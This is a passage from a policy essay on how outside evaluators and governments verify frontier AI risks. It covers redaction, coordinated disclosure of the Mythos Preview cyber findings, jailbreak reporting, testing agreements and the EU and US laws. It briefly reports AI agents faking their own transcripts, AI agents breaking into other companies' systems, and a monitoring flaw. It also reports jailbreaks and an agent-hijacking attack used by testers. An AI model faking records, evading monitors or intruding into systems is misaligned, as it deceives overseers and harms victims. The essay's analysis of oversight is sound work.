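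Evaluators could make these statements more useful without revealing the secrets. They could say whether the missing evidence would probably make a reader more or less concerned, and label each redaction as protection against attackers, protection against rivals or something else. An independent observer could read both versions and confirm that the labels were fair. This is practical, since Anthropic had already shown METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its 2025 sabotage report. The developer would have to share the secrets with one more person, but if it already trusts six evaluators, it can probably find another person it trusts.

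### Should the evidence be public?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to rely on private verification for AI. An auditor can check a company's accounts in private because accountants have agreed on what the accounts should show. There is no established method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and developers' claims about this are mostly too vague to verify. Cotra therefore thinks outsiders should work more like scientists, testing ideas about the risks and publishing as much of the evidence as they can.

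She sees three benefits. Developers could learn one another's safety methods in enough detail to try them, which competition law and rivalry make difficult in private. Scientists who don't profit from faster AI development could help set standards. And outsiders could tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to developers. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they could form their own view of what the evidence meant.

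Cotra works at METR and helped investigate OpenAI, though she wrote in a personal capacity. She thinks a careful reader of the resulting report can interpret the findings about as well as she can. She accepts that evaluators will have to leave some things out to protect intellectual property. The Anthropic assessment, which METR published six weeks after her essay, shows how much evaluators can leave out for that reason.

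The case for secrecy is strongest for the kind of evidence in that assessment. To explain exactly why its research is speeding up, Anthropic might have to reveal methods that rivals could use to speed up theirs. Cotra's first benefit would then become a danger, because rivals would be learning how to build more powerful models.

Her argument is much stronger for evidence about safeguards and misbehaviour. If one developer discovers that its agents can fake their own transcripts, every other developer should know, and knowing this does little to help anyone train a better model. The main exception is a flaw that attackers could exploit before anyone has fixed it. A developer that wants to redact other evidence of this kind should have to explain what harm publication would do.

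A delay might satisfy both sides when the redacted evidence is about the speed of research. Training methods lose much of their commercial value as rivals catch up, so a developer could agree to publish the evidence after a year or two. Outsiders could then check whether the evaluator had judged it well, which would give them a better reason to trust or distrust the evaluator's next verdict. But the evidence would come too late to help them decide what to do about the models in the original report.

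## Dangerous findings: telling those who need to know

A developer can publish a trade secret whenever it is willing to bear the loss. But publishing evidence that a model can help someone break into a hospital's computers or grow a pathogen may help an attacker harm people who had no say in the decision, so the developer's consent doesn't make it safe. Secrecy can also harm these people, because a hospital can't repair a weakness that nobody has told it about.

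### Four layers of a finding

Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, set out Anthropic's evidence but left out the details of most of the flaws. A finding like this has four layers, which carry different risks. (An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw.)

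| Layer | Example from Mythos Preview | Is it usually safe to publish? |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The model is too dangerous for general release | Yes |
| Score | It produced 181 working exploits in a test based on the Firefox browser, where an older model had managed two | Yes |
| Method | How the testers set up the model and the test | In outline, but not techniques that make a model more dangerous |
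| Harmful output | The exploits, and details of unrepaired flaws | Only after a repair, if one is possible |

Readers need to know some of the method to interpret the score. Carlini and colleagues disclose that the Firefox test left out some of the browser's usual defences. Without this information, readers would find the figure of 181 more alarming than they should, and disclosing it gives attackers almost no help. Evaluators should therefore publish the conditions of a test even when they hold back part of the method, such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards.

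The verdict is the safest layer to disclose, although in Ding's model even a warning without details can lead a rival to speed up. At the other extreme, an evaluator may have to permanently withhold a model's workable instructions for making a pathogen, because most biological findings have no equivalent of a software patch.

### Coordinated disclosure

Software security has a standard way to handle dangerous details, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the people who maintain the software, gives them time to fix it, and then publishes the details. The delay protects users until the flaw is fixed, and the deadline gives the maintainers a reason to hurry. Publication lets other programmers learn from the mistake and everyone check the finder's claim. Anthropic withheld documents about the flaws Mythos Preview found, and promised to publish them within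 135 days of reporting each flaw.

AI has made the last step riskier. Attackers can study a released repair to learn what was wrong, and Carlini and colleagues report that a model can now turn a public notice into a working exploit much faster than a skilled person could. Users therefore have less time to install the update before attackers can exploit the flaw.

### When the flaw is in a model

A programmer can usually repair a security bug by rewriting the faulty lines and checking that the attack no longer works. A model's behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together, so there are no faulty lines to rewrite. A model trained to refuse one harmful request may still answer the same request when it is worded differently.

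Many companies respond by not treating such flaws as vulnerabilities. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) covers the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products, 36% of which had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, but only three accepted them as vulnerabilities. Google says in its policy that preventing jailbreaks fully "may be completely infeasible" and that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. The second reason addresses the worry that one customer might read another's data, but not the risk that a user might get help with a weapon.

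By contrast, ten policies mentioned model extraction (the theft of a model through its interface), and nine of them accepted reports of it. Companies were more willing to accept reports of threats to their own property than of some threats to the public. Exceptions include companies with a separate channel for misuse reports, and a reward programme for jailbreaks that work on almost any request.

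A fixed deadline is hard to justify when the developer can't remove the flaw. Publishing a jailbreak after 90 days would hand it to attackers while it still worked. The tester could instead publish the verdict and the success rate at the deadline, and release the prompts only once they had stopped working. Meanwhile, the developer could add filters or restrict who can use the model. Neither measure will help much if anyone can already download the weights.

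The same flaw can also affect several companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors. A tester who wants to warn every affected company has to find and fill in several forms, each with 7 to 53 fields. Fear of breaking competition law may also discourage companies from cooperating. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) describes a proposed US bill meant to remove that fear.

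Longpre and colleagues built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, that sends one report to whichever developers and coordinating bodies the tester chooses. It follows an earlier paper that Longpre co-wrote in 2025 in accepting any kind of flaw, whether or not the flaw has caused harm. It doesn't keep the reports, which is sensible because a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract thieves. Nobody has yet measured whether the tool leads to faster repairs.

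Even a private report can be a crime if it contains sexual images of children. Possessing these images is illegal, in some cases even when a model generated them, so a tester may not be able to keep or send the evidence. FLARE-AI refuses such reports and directs people to the appropriate authorities.

### Protecting people who test in good faith

Testing a model without an invitation can break the developer's terms of use. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed flaws. They proposed a safe harbour, a commitment not to punish good-faith testing.

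Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. But only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI, so about 32 both mentioned it and offered some form of safe harbour. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI testing that any company can adopt. CyberScoop compared it to the US Justice Department's decision four years earlier to stop seeking charges against good-faith security researchers.

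A company's promise covers only its own systems and doesn't bind prosecutors. If it protects only people who look for flaws the company accepts, it will leave out many who test for jailbreaks. New laws may not provide the missing protection. According to Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), none of ten US state bills on frontier AI contains a safe harbour even for researchers who use AI to find flaws in ordinary software.

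### A head start for defenders

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, access to Mythos Preview (Schneier on Security, *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, 2026). They could use it to find and repair flaws in important software before models with similar abilities became widely available. In June, Anthropic began to admit more organisations, according to Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026).

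Anthropic has also used Mythos Preview and its other models to search open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
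| Repaired | 629 |

Coordinated disclosure assumes that maintainers can repair flaws about as fast as people report them, and here they couldn't. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives an even lower count of repairs, with 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of its findings, only 15 more than in September. The total on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 208 over roughly the same period. VulnCheck's researcher had noticed a similar mismatch in September, so neither number is entirely reliable. Even at the dashboard's faster pace, maintainers would need more than three years to clear the other 4,458 reports.

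The 135-day limit also starts only when Anthropic reports a flaw, so most of the 37,966 possible flaws have no publication date, although many may turn out to be mistakes or duplicates. Someone else may find the real ones before Anthropic reports them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, by a VulnCheck researcher (Garrity, 2026), lists 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them, and an attacker could have found those too.

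Anthropic has tried to go faster by sending 3,225 of its reports straight to maintainers without the same outside check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for everything. This leaves the checking to them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 34 reports from Anthropic. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low in severity. Other projects may get better results, because curl's code has already had so much scrutiny. But Anthropic's published accuracy rate of 94.2% covers only findings that the security firms reviewed, and it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

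### Judging a claim without its best evidence

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fixed less than 1% of the flaws the model had found. Carlini and colleagues conceded that withholding the unfixed flaws made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about two abilities that Anthropic had described together: finding flaws and turning known flaws into exploits.

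Epoch AI combined about fifteen exploit tests into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months). Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance. It explained that some people had thought the two models were equal because they had looked at results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests too easy to separate the models.

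Epoch AI was much less sure about finding flaws. Among 21 well-known organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so people were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

Outsiders could check the first claim more easily because many exploit tests use flaws that are already public, so nobody has to reveal a dangerous secret. But a model's training data may describe these flaws. Carlini and colleagues saw this in a few cases, when Mythos Preview cited published explanations of how to exploit the flaws it was working on. Previously unknown flaws avoid this problem, but Anthropic couldn't safely publish them.

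A developer can publish the number of flaws a model finds without revealing the flaws themselves. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview and two older models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories, while each older model caused roughly 250 to 275. It also took full control of ten programs, and neither older model took full control of any. These results support the claim that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws, but the test counts finding and exploiting them together, and Anthropic ran it itself. An outside evaluator could repeat the test with the same budget for each model and publish only the totals.

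The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up" and reported significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI notes that it completed one of these simulations in three out of ten attempts, and that no other model had ever completed it. Quinn reported that the institute couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The results are therefore good evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually capable, but weaker evidence of how much damage it could have done.

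Some of the evidence may never become public. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* that tests of Mythos had exposed flaws in classified systems, where outsiders cannot inspect the flaws or the repairs.

### What the hashes prove

Anthropic published hashes of its unreleased findings. Its launch post lists 15, for documents about web browsers, a smartphone's lock screen and encryption software, among other things. Each hash lets readers check later that Anthropic already had the document when it published the hash.

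Until then, the hashes prove very little. Carlini and colleagues say that the files "could be empty". Even after a document comes out, its hash doesn't show that the flaw is serious or that an AI found it without help. Others have to establish this by studying the document and the software.

The ledger, which Anthropic opened in May, extends the idea to 7,349 findings. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hashed document names the software and describes the flaw, how to reproduce it and how severe Claude judged it to be. Anthropic publishes the document after the disclosure period ends, and anyone can then recompute the hash. The commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared, so proving the timing requires an independently saved copy of the page.

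A dishonest company could publish hashes of thousands of guesses and reveal only the ones that turned out to be right. Anthropic's rule against removing hashes from the ledger makes that easier to spot. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the document stays secret but the hash remains, marked as withdrawn. About 28% of the entries are now either withdrawn or duplicates. The ledger still covers less than a fifth of the possible flaws, so readers can't tell from it what the rest are like.

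Fixing Claude's severity ratings in advance also helps, because Anthropic can't quietly lower them later. At launch, Carlini and colleagues reported that security contractors' ratings exactly matched Claude's in 89% of 198 cases. Garrity later found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude had called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers may understate flaws in their own software, but they also know better than a contractor whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. Anthropic's early estimate of thousands of additional serious flaws was therefore probably too high.

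### Danger as advertising

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising the model's power. Garrity wondered whether Glasswing was an "overhyped marketing campaign". Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic's version of the announcement: "Oh, we have this powerful model, but you can't evaluate it yourself." Even Wiblin, who had made a video that critics called alarmist, put himself at "50/50" on the question in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

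Anthropic had something to gain, but that doesn't make the claim false. Epoch AI found real gaps in the evidence and still concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'". Anthropic also gave up sales by restricting access, but that is weak evidence of sincerity because a company might accept a short delay for so much publicity.

VulnCheck adds that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it attributes to Anthropic. That could mean Anthropic exaggerated the danger, or that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers used them. The figure is also weak evidence of what attackers could have done with the model itself.

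A developer could also claim danger to hide a result that was merely embarrassing. The four layers make this harder, because fear of attackers justifies withholding an exploit but rarely justifies withholding a score or the conditions of a test. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic published scores that critics could dispute and, in most cases, made secrecy depend on whether a repair existed. Maintainers can check that condition themselves, which they couldn't do if Anthropic had simply called the evidence confidential.

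## Testing agreements and legal powers of governments

A developer that can't safely publish a dangerous finding may still be able to show it to a government. Security agencies already guard secrets whose release could get people killed, and they don't sell AI models. But a government can also regulate the developer, buy its products or fail to protect the developer's secrets, so a developer may hesitate to show officials something it would show an independent evaluator such as METR.

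### What makes a government different

Governments hold classified information that developers aren't allowed to see. A company that wants to stop its model from helping people build nuclear weapons will struggle to write a test for this, because many of the people who would recognise a correct answer are bound by secrecy laws. They can't always explain why a question matters without revealing what makes the answer dangerous.

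In 2025, Anthropic worked on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear warheads. The agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it could safely share, and Anthropic used them to build a filter for worrying conversations about nuclear technology. In early tests on made-up conversations, the filter was right 96% of the time. The agency could help without teaching Anthropic how a warhead works or reading real customers' messages.

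Governments can also punish leaks. A US official who reveals a company's trade secrets without permission can go to prison for up to a year and lose their job. An evaluator that carelessly breaks a confidentiality agreement usually risks only a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. Since governments don't compete with frontier developers, officials also have little commercial reason to misuse a training method.

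Governments' other interests are harder to set aside. In July 2025, the US defence department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A developer may fear losing a sale over a bad test result, and officials who rely on a model may not want to find fault with it. If a developer volunteers evidence of a problem, the government may also use that evidence in an enforcement case against it. The National Security Agency (NSA) both protects American computers and breaks into foreign ones, so a new hacking technique could be useful to it.

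### One joint test, from access to report

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called them the first of their kind. According to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024), the agreements would give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release, and support joint research on risks. Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) noted that the agreements weren't legally binding. Either company could therefore stop cooperating without breaking the law. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both developers.

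The two institutes soon tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic gave them access before it released the model on October 22, 2024. Each institute ran its own tests, which covered biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards.

Having two testers helped because their hacking tests gave different impressions of whether the new model was ahead. On the US institute's 40 public challenges, the model solved 32.5% and the best comparison model 35%, a difference of one challenge. On the British institute's apprentice-level tasks, the model solved 36% and the best comparison model 29%. The institutes agreed on safeguards, which both could usually get round with jailbreaks.

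They published their report on November 19, four weeks after the release, which was too late for the public to use the results to argue about whether Anthropic should release the model. They described the findings as preliminary and wrote that more time and resources might have changed the conclusions.

Some later tests gave evaluators deeper access. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had given the British institute unreleased versions of its biological safeguards, the written reasoning of its safety monitor, and models with some protections removed. The US institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Its staff found two security flaws that looked useless at first because of OpenAI's other defences. When they combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, they could take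 control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

The staff couldn't have known in advance that those two flaws would matter, so a short list of approved questions would probably have missed the attack. This is a good argument for letting government testers explore. But exploring takes time, and the British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 that same month.

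### What the public knows about the terms

On May 5, 2026, the US centre signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release. Developers may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. MeriTalk reports that the centre had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

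Outsiders can't compare the old terms with the new ones because NIST announced the 2024 agreements without publishing their text. They know which companies signed, roughly when officials get access and what kind of research the agreements support, but not how long officials may keep a model, whether a developer can edit or block a report, or what happens if a secret leaks. The British government published a memorandum it signed with OpenAI in July 2025, but it is more a statement of shared aims than a contract for testing.

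The right to edit is the most important of the missing terms. METR's work on Anthropic told readers that Anthropic could redact non-public information, and when important evidence was missing. But readers of a government report may not know whether anyone had a similar right. An agency could fix this by publishing a standard agreement with only model names and technical arrangements removed, which would reveal almost nothing to a rival developer.

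### A month of early access

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, gave the security agencies a larger role. It directs them to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

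An earlier draft called for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Thirty days contain about 21 working days, so a developer that granted the full period would just meet the 20-day minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose for outside testing. But 30 days is the maximum, so a developer could comply with the order by offering only a week.

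The order addresses developers' fears about leaks more directly than the 2024 announcements did. It subjects access to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and non-disclosure. The restriction on use could be especially valuable because it might stop one agency from passing a developer's secrets to another for a different purpose.

Classified tests also keep the questions away from developers, at least until testing begins. Officials can then either send the questions to the developer's servers, which discloses them outside government, or run the model on a classified computer, which requires the developer to hand over its weights. A secure enclave might help, but both the developer and the people who guard state secrets would have to accept it.

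Classification also makes the result harder to use. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer might learn that its model had crossed a threshold but not which ability was responsible, and could then struggle to fix the problem. Outsiders would know even less and couldn't judge whether the threshold was sensible.

The arrangement also depends on developers telling officials about their models, and the order explicitly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models. The rules of the voluntary scheme were also hard to access. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged the White House in September to publish its security framework.

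### The White House Accord

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.

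The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that AI companies agreed to let "independent auditors" assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. This is a narrow question, because an auditor could confirm that a model works as intended even if its designers intended something reckless. The companies also promised to work to keep their tools from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, which is closer to what had gone wrong in the summer.

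The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has to do:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
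| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance |

The timetable sets a date for hiring an auditor but not for finishing the audit, and none of the five commitments specifies what the auditor may see. Two companies could therefore both meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if one shows its auditor only a few prepared documents and the other gives its auditor the same access as an employee.

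In October, the administration's AI task force also told developers directly to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Developers may take the warning seriously even without a law behind it, because the government buys their products. But this pressure can end as soon as officials lose interest, and it may not affect smaller developers that sell nothing to the government.

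### Who controls the government's evaluator?

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order directing federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The US testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the White House had informally asked CAISSI's officials to report to one of its offices. The Associated Press relied on two anonymous former officials, and the White House didn't answer its specific questions. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, had reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and report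 to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months before. The two stories describe somewhat different arrangements, but both suggest the White House had gained more control over the centre.

Critics told the Associated Press that political officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and money. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, while METR raised roughly seven times CAISSI's annual budget in six months. The director appointed in April lasted only days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

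These arguments are compatible, since a centre with the president's attention might get faster access to a model and also find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses the president's allies. The informality of the arrangement makes the second problem worse, because if a White House official quietly discourages a report, there may be no document to disclose. METR, by contrast, had a written agreement that gave it the right to tell readers Anthropic had asked for redactions.

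CAISI had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In September 2025, it had published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It needed no permission to test them, because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights. The lack of reports on American models could mean that the centre found nothing serious, that someone suppressed what it found, or that it had stopped testing. As with a company's missing test result, outsiders can infer more from the lack of reports if they know which tests took place.

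A government could better protect its evaluator by legally requiring it to publish a list of every model it tests and by giving its head a fixed term. Neither step would reveal a developer's secrets. The British institute has more money, but it also depends on developers' consent because it has no legal power to demand a model.

### What the EU can demand

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office legal powers that don't depend on a provider's consent. The office can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. If those aren't enough to judge whether the provider is complying with the law, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

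For such an evaluation, the Commission can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can appoint outside experts to conduct it. Under the Act's timetable, these powers began on August 2, 2026. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The earlier calculation of expected losses shows why the size of the fine matters. Suppose a developer has a secret worth $20 billion and a turnover of €10 billion, so the largest possible fine is €300 million. If an exceptionally careful regulator adds a 0.5% chance of a leak, the developer's expected loss from complying is $100 million, and it does better to comply if it expects the full fine. If an ordinary regulator adds a 2% chance, the expected loss is $400 million, and a developer that cared only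 about money might prefer to pay the fine. A regulator that improves its own security therefore makes its legal powers more effective.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect developers' trade secrets, including source code, and to keep the information they receive secure. They may request only what is strictly necessary for assessing risks and using their powers, and they must delete it once they no longer need it.

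Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code requires independent outside evaluations of the most capable models. A signatory can skip them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The code requires "appropriate" access, but the meaning of that term is open to dispute, which is why Charnock and colleagues proposed their levels AL1 to AL3. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act's legal duties still apply to the company.

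### What American states require

The main American laws on frontier models come from the states, and they rely more on publication and reports than on inspection.

| Law | What developers must disclose | What stays private | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model to the public, serious incidents to the state | Redacted parts of published documents, individual incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
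| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans to the public, serious incidents to the state within 72 hours | Redacted parts of published documents | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Evidence to an independent auditor, a summary to the public | Most of the evidence behind the summary | Audits required from January 2028 |

The heaviest duties in all three fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. AVERI, the nonprofit that took part in the Gemini enclave pilot, had endorsed it, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

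SB 53 has unusually clear rules on redaction. A developer may remove information from a published document to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

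A rule like California's would have helped readers of METR's November assessment, who couldn't tell which redactions protected Anthropic from rivals and which might have served some other purpose. The rule still relies on developers to describe their own redactions honestly. Nobody has to routinely compare the redacted and full versions, but an investigator who later obtained the full text could check whether the explanation was true, which should discourage the more blatant misuses of redaction.

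SB 53's treatment of incident reports is less satisfactory. The law exempts them from the state's public records law, which is reasonable if they describe flaws that attackers could use. But it defines a reportable incident narrowly. Goyal and colleagues note that the break-in at Hugging Face didn't qualify, because the law concentrates on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and on how models behave when they aren't being evaluated. OpenAI therefore had no duty under SB 53 to tell California about the break-in.

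The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. A developer that expected to lose $5 million by revealing a secret wouldn't reveal it just to avoid that fine. The law mostly avoids this conflict by letting developers redact such secrets. New York allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither state gives officials the power to test a model themselves, as Article 92 of the EU AI Act does.

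### Proposals in Congress

A federal law could impose one set of duties across the country. One proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), hadn't become law by December 2026. Goyal and colleagues also point to proposed federal legislation that would require audits of frontier developers.

Anthropic has been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic accepted that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

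The critics have a good point about the court test. The best evidence of an imminent catastrophe would probably be in the company's internal test results or its records of what the model had done. Officials would need a strong power to obtain that evidence before they could block a release. Otherwise, they would have to prove the danger without it. A court is still a sensible safeguard against a government that wants to punish a company it dislikes, but the law could set a lower standard for ordering an inspection than for blocking a model.

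The arguments for and against licensing evaluators are more evenly balanced. Licensing could prevent a developer from choosing an evaluator with little skill or with friends in the company, but it could also let officials refuse a licence to an evaluator whose findings they disliked, which is a realistic worry given what has happened at CAISSI. A public standard for competence and independence, with a right of appeal, would reduce both risks.

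### Does compulsion dissolve the paradox?

Legal compulsion solves part of the problem. In Arrow's example, the seller can keep the secret if the buyer won't pay, but a developer facing a legal order can't refuse so easily. If every developer has to disclose, cooperating no longer puts one at a disadvantage to its rivals. A developer also can't treat disclosure as a favour and demand control over the report in return.

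Governments can promise confidentiality in exchange for disclosure, and courts may hold them to it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered safety data that pesticide makers had to give a federal agency before they could sell their products. For some years, the law had guaranteed that trade secrets in the data would stay confidential. The court held that disclosing data submitted under that guarantee could be a taking of property, and the government would then owe compensation. Monsanto had no such claim over data it submitted after the law changed to allow disclosure, because it knew the terms and chose to sell pesticides anyway. A legislature can therefore make disclosure a condition of selling a product, as long as it states the terms first.

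Knowing what to demand is harder. Article 92 requires a request for access to state its purpose and reasons, and Article 78 allows officials to ask only for what is strictly necessary. These rules protect developers from open-ended searches, but officials often can't show that a document is necessary until they have read it. For example, they would have had difficulty justifying a request in advance about the flaw that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring, which depended on a single software setting.

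The AI Act gives officials some ways to learn what to ask. Before requesting access, they can talk with a developer about its internal tests and safeguards, and the scientific panel can alert them to risks. An employee who has seen a relevant document can also tell officials that it exists. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reporting them internally.

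Governments could also give inspectors a standing right of access. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they can watch daily work and follow up on anything unusual. An AI inspector with similar powers would resemble METR's team inside Anthropic, except that the company couldn't end the visit. The inspector would need to understand frontier models well enough to notice anything unusual, and a centre with $10 million a year would struggle to compete with developers to hire many such people.

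Compelled disclosure can also discourage testing. A developer that must hand over every alarming result, but has no duty to test, may prefer not to run the test. The AI Act addresses this by requiring providers of the most capable models to test them and document the work.

### One store for everyone's secrets

Suppose five developers each have a secret worth $5 billion, and each shows it to a separate evaluator with a 0.5% chance of a leak. Their total expected loss is $125 million. If they all have to give their secrets to one agency with the same chance of a leak, the expected loss is still $125 million, but a single break-in could cost them $25 billion. A thief who would ignore one evaluator might spend years trying to get into the agency. If that effort raised the chance of a leak to 1%, the expected loss would double to $250 million.

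Governments can spend more on security than a small nonprofit, so a leak might be less likely. But they also attract the best-funded attackers, and they do lose secrets. In 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA. Attackers used one of them, EternalBlue, to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. A stolen file on how to defeat a model's safeguards could be worse, since there might be no fix to install.

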